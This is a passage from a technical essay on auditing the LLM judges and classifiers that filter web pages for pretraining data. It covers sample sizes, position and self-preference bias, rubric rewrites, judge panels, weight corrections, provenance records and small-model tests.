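To check that all the versions have the same content, software can list the names, dates and numbers in the cleaned page and look for them in each rewrite. It will miss changes of meaning, which models may be prone to make. *CLEAR*, a 2025 study of how language models rewrite arguments, notes that they tend towards a positive tone and raises the possibility that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. Somebody should therefore read at least a sample of the pairs and compare their claims.

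The auditor drops the documents that fail and reports how many failed. Rambling first-hand accounts will probably fail most often, and dropping them would leave mostly pages that were already orderly. The human edits have to pass the same check, since editors also cut details.

### Scoring the versions

The auditor scores each version separately with both the judge and the classifier that copies it, using the same settings as in production. Some classifiers read only the first 512 tokens, so the simplest solution is to sample pages short enough to fit. Alternatively, the auditor can score a page in pieces and average the scores, as *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) did for 322 million educational pages.

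If the judge compares texts in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues give a useful test for the results. Suppose a judge has a stable preference between two texts and picks the one it prefers with probability *p*, independently each time. It then names a different winner when the order changes with probability

*2p(1 − p)*,

which is never more than one half. Their Gemma judge changed its verdict in 78.8 per cent of pairs, which noise alone cannot explain, so it must have been responding largely to position.

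At least three rewriters from different families should produce the machine versions. The auditor can then compare how several judges score the same rewriter's text, to separate a judge's preference for text from its own family from a general preference for machine text.

### How many documents to score

Because every version comes from the same document, the auditor needs to consider only the spread of the differences between versions, which is usually smaller than the spread of the scores themselves. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference *δ* at the 5 per cent significance level, the audit needs about

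*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²*

documents, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31 | 283 | 1,130 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 502 | 2,009 |
| 1.0 | 87 | 785 | 3,140 |

The middle row is a reasonable starting point, but its 0.8 is assumed, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report average scores but not how much the differences varied. A 50-document pilot would give a better figure.

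Detecting a gap as large as the one they found takes only 56 documents, few enough for a small team to edit and grade by hand. The individual steps in the invented audit are much smaller, and detecting a machine-origin effect of 0.10 takes 502 documents. Human editing costs the most, and a team that can afford only 100 edited pages will reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 or more. Family effects may well be smaller than 0.10 and could require thousands of documents, but only a model has to rewrite them. An auditor who tests all four steps should use a stricter significance level, such as 1.25 per cent for each, which raises the 56 and 502 documents to about 79 and 714.

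The effect on the corpus depends on how many pages cross the threshold. If 7 per cent of pages rise above it after rewriting and 1 per cent fall below, about 170 documents are enough to detect the imbalance. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) advises developers to repeat such audits periodically, because a judge's behaviour can change when its maker updates the model.

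### Rubrics that name content and rule out polish

Rewriting the rubric is the easiest remedy, since it changes only the instructions to the judge. A replacement for the FineWeb-Edu rubric could ask what a reader would learn from the page and whether its claims are correct, and could tell the judge to ignore how well the page reads. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models that predict which chatbot answer people will prefer overrate length, list-like structure, technical jargon, vagueness, and agreement with the user. All but the last could also appear in a rewritten web page, so the new rubric could tell the judge not to reward them.

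Garrod and colleagues at Fab AI replaced the single educational score with separate rubrics, including ones for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. For each rubric, they had GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two passages and told it to ignore length, order and language. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these choices, and its scores matched the judge's choice in 92 per cent of new pairs. The new scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.33 with the FineWeb-Edu score, so the wording of a rubric strongly affects which pages score well.

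This is not yet evidence that such rubrics reduce a preference for machine text, because Garrod and colleagues did not compare human and machine versions of the same pages. Their rubric for teaching structure rewards clear sequencing and accessible language, the same qualities a rewriter adds. On preschool material, scores from their factual accuracy rubric formed two separate peaks, and the team suggests this may be because fairy tales are not factually accurate. Filtering on accuracy alone could therefore remove even more fiction than the FineWeb-Edu classifier already does.

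It is also uncertain whether judges follow an instruction to ignore polish. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time.

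Soumik then tried several changes to the judging procedure. The most successful combined a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second verdict with the answers in the opposite order, recording a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not significant. Some of the improvement may come from the tie rule, since a tie counted as correct whenever people had also called the pair a tie. Closer agreement with people on chatbot answers also does not necessarily mean a weaker preference for formatting, and the rubric rewards clarity.

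Instructions can also target the bias directly. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two methods: warning the judge about a particular bias, and having it check its first verdict for bias and reconsider. Its test counts how often the judge picks the correct answer when the pair of answers includes a planted feature that triggers bias. Judgements of educational value have no correct answer, so results on that test would not transfer directly to web pages. Step-by-step reasoning alone is an unreliable remedy, as Roytburg and colleagues found for self-preference.

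Extra passes take more compute, but the judge grades only the sample that trains the classifier, so doubling its work is practical. A judge given a warning might overcorrect and mark down good human writing. If so, the scores of the human edits would fall in the audit.

A developer can use software to strip headings, bullet points and bold type from every text before scoring, rather than rely on the judge to follow instructions about formatting. This removes the rewrites' formatting advantage without changing their wording.

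### Judges from other families and panels

Using a judge from a different model family than the rewriter removes any extra score the judge would give to text from its own family. This has no downside if an equally good judge is available. The evidence for it is moderate, since family effects in direct comparisons are typically a few percentage points and vary by judge.

A panel of judges from several model families depends less on any one family's preferences, but the choice of judges can still change the results. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the two writers, 18.5 per cent of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across four families. They advise against letting a family that supplies the texts dominate the panel, and they recommend that researchers report how the results change when the panel's members change.

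But a panel can only cancel errors that its members don't share. Suppose each judge's bias towards machine text is

*bias of judge j = g + fⱼ*,

where *g* is a preference common to all language models and *fⱼ* is specific to the judge. Averaging many judges shrinks the *fⱼ* part towards zero and leaves *g* untouched. The data from Laurito and colleagues suggest that *g* is the larger part, so a panel would remove the smaller problem. It could also create false confidence, because unanimous judges look more reliable than a single one.

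Shared errors also make a panel smaller than it looks. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* judges is worth

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth only two. That is the ratio in the title of a 2026 paper by Kohli, "Nine judges, two effective votes", which Awuni and colleagues cite. Soumik's review of earlier work also reports mixed results, with one study in which varied panels were more reliable and another in which extra perspectives amplified some biases.

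How the developer combines the scores also matters. Nemotron-CC required a high rank from only one classifier, while Garrod and colleagues required a page to score above the median on all three of their quality measures, which kept 16 per cent of the pages. If the stricter rule were applied to classifiers trained on different judges, a page would need a good rating from every classifier, so a preference peculiar to one of them would seldom decide the outcome.

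### Matched text in the classifier's training set

To stop a classifier from using style as a shortcut, a developer can choose training examples in which style and quality vary independently. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this for length. They found that a classifier with OpenOrca as its good examples gave short web pages higher scores, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than ordinary pages. Changing the lengths of the good examples removed the bias only when the team also chose ordinary pages of matching length.

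The equivalent for machine prose is to include machine and human text at every quality level. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a related method to train judges. For each question, a model writes plausible wrong answers with a feature that judges are known to favour, and the judge is then trained to reject them. A check discarded 11.9 per cent of the generated answers because they had not come out as intended. A corpus classifier could similarly be trained on pages that teach nothing, such as the customer's tea review, written in fluent textbook prose and given a low grade.

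If a biased judge grades the new machine versions, the classifier will learn the bias that the new versions were meant to remove. It is safer to give each rewrite the grade of its cleaned source, provided the rewrite keeps the facts. Matching also corrects only the features that the developer thought to match, and a new rewriter may produce patterns that no training example covers.

A developer can also correct a finished classifier by removing the direction in which machine rewriting shifts the numbers that represent a page. Huang and colleagues did this with search rankers, estimating the direction on one group of datasets and testing the correction on another. The correction still reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations of ranker and dataset when they replaced Llama 2's passages with ones by Qwen3 32B, so it does not depend on one rewriter.

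For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the same correction would be a single calculation, because its score is a weighted sum of the numbers for each page. Let *d* be the average difference between the numbers for the machine rewrites and those for the human edits in the audit. The classifier's average gap between the two, before rounding, is then *w · d*, where *w* is its list of weights. With *n = d ÷ |d|*, the corrected weights are

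*w′ = w − (w · n) × n*,

and *w′ · d* is exactly zero, so the average gap disappears on the audited pages.

The correction may remove too much of the gap. If blind graders found part of the gap deserved, the developer should remove only the rest. The correction will also lower the scores of human-written pages that resemble machine prose, including some good textbooks. Huang and colleagues measured its effect on search ranking, so its effect on a corpus and on the model trained on that corpus is unknown.

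### Recording where each document came from

Some remedies leave the scorer unchanged and depend on knowing which documents a model wrote. A developer knows this for its own rewrites if the pipeline records it. The record for each document should include the source's web address and crawl date, the rewriter and its version, the prompt, the scores of both source and rewrite, and the result of the fact check. This takes little storage, and without it nobody can later find out which scorer's rating led to a document being included or remove one rewriter's output.

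With such a record, a developer can score the cleaned source page instead of the rewrite. The rewrite's style then has no influence on whether the document enters the corpus, so rewriters can no longer raise their acceptance rate by matching the scorer's preferences. This has a serious drawback, because the developer loses the useful rewrites of pages that filters reject. A source score also cannot detect a bad rewrite, so it works best as a check on content, alongside tests of whether the rewrite is faithful.

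A less drastic option is to rank rewrites only against other rewrites and organic pages only against other organic pages. If the scorer gives every rewrite an extra 0.3 points, this no longer affects the ranking. A developer who uses fixed thresholds can get the same result by raising the threshold for rewrites by 0.3. In the earlier bell-curve example, both groups would then pass at the same rate. But any bias that varies between rewrites remains, so a textbook-style rewrite still scores higher than a plainer one. Developers also have to decide without the scorer how much of the corpus each group should fill.

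Many developers fix the share of organic text in advance, often at half. This remedy has the best training evidence, since models trained only on rewrites lost commonsense ability and regained it when organic text was restored. It stops rewrites from crowding out organic pages, but the same scorer still chooses among those pages. If the scorer favours polished prose there too, the corpus can lose the forum posts and reviews that the fixed share was supposed to protect. Since recent crawls also contain machine text, a developer can reserve part of the organic share for pages crawled before 2022, though these contain nothing about later events.

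Detectors are the only way to find unlabelled machine text on the web, but they also flag some human writing. Suppose a detector catches 72.5 per cent of machine pages and flags 4.5 per cent of human ones, as the open Pangram model did on English text. In a crawl with 24 per cent machine text, about one in six flagged pages would be human. In an older crawl with 2 per cent, it would be three in four. Deleting flagged pages from the older crawl would remove mainly human writing, and careful, formal writing would probably be removed most often because its wording is predictable. Detectors are better suited to estimating the machine share of a whole corpus, where the errors can be corrected for.

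### Training small models on the selected text

After changing a scorer, the developer still has to find out whether the newly selected text trains a better model. Garrod and colleagues show how to do this with moderate computing time. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens each. Mathematics and code made up the same 30 per cent of every mixture, and only the web text differed. Each run took about 48 hours on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, while scoring the pages took some 2,300 hours on newer H200 chips.

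| Web text in the mixture | Average accuracy on nine tests |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.381 |
| Pages above the median on all three measures | 0.390 |
| Pages chosen with a stricter bar for teaching structure | 0.396 |
| Half stricter selection, half DCLM | 0.396 |

All three new mixtures beat FineWeb-Edu, but the gains come mostly from two tests. The team trained each model only once, so the error bars cover variation from the choice of test questions but not between training runs. The candidate pages also came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with more duplicates removed, which may account for part of the gain. A stricter threshold for teaching structure gave a better result than equal thresholds, so the criterion closest to polish did no visible harm here.

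In all nine tests, the model chooses among given answers. A check on a debiased scorer should also include tests where the model writes its own answers, because Jiao and Xiong found differences between selection methods on such tests that did not appear on multiple-choice tests.

Results from small models predict those from larger ones fairly well, at least for crude differences in text quality. Nait Saada and colleagues ran their scrambled-text comparison on models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The set that trained the better model was mostly the same at each size, although its advantage narrowed with more training text. Machine phrasing is a subtler difference than scrambled words, so the developer should repeat each run with several random seeds before trusting a gap of a point or less.

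The comparison needs at least three corpora of equal size from the same pool: one selected by the original scorer, one by the corrected scorer and one at random. Besides running the usual tests, the developer can measure how well the model trained on each corpus predicts human pages from before 2022, including the reviews, stories and forum posts that an educational filter tends to reject. If the corrected scorer improves those predictions without lowering the test results, the correction was worth making. If the test results fall, the developer has to decide whether a wider range of human writing is worth the loss.
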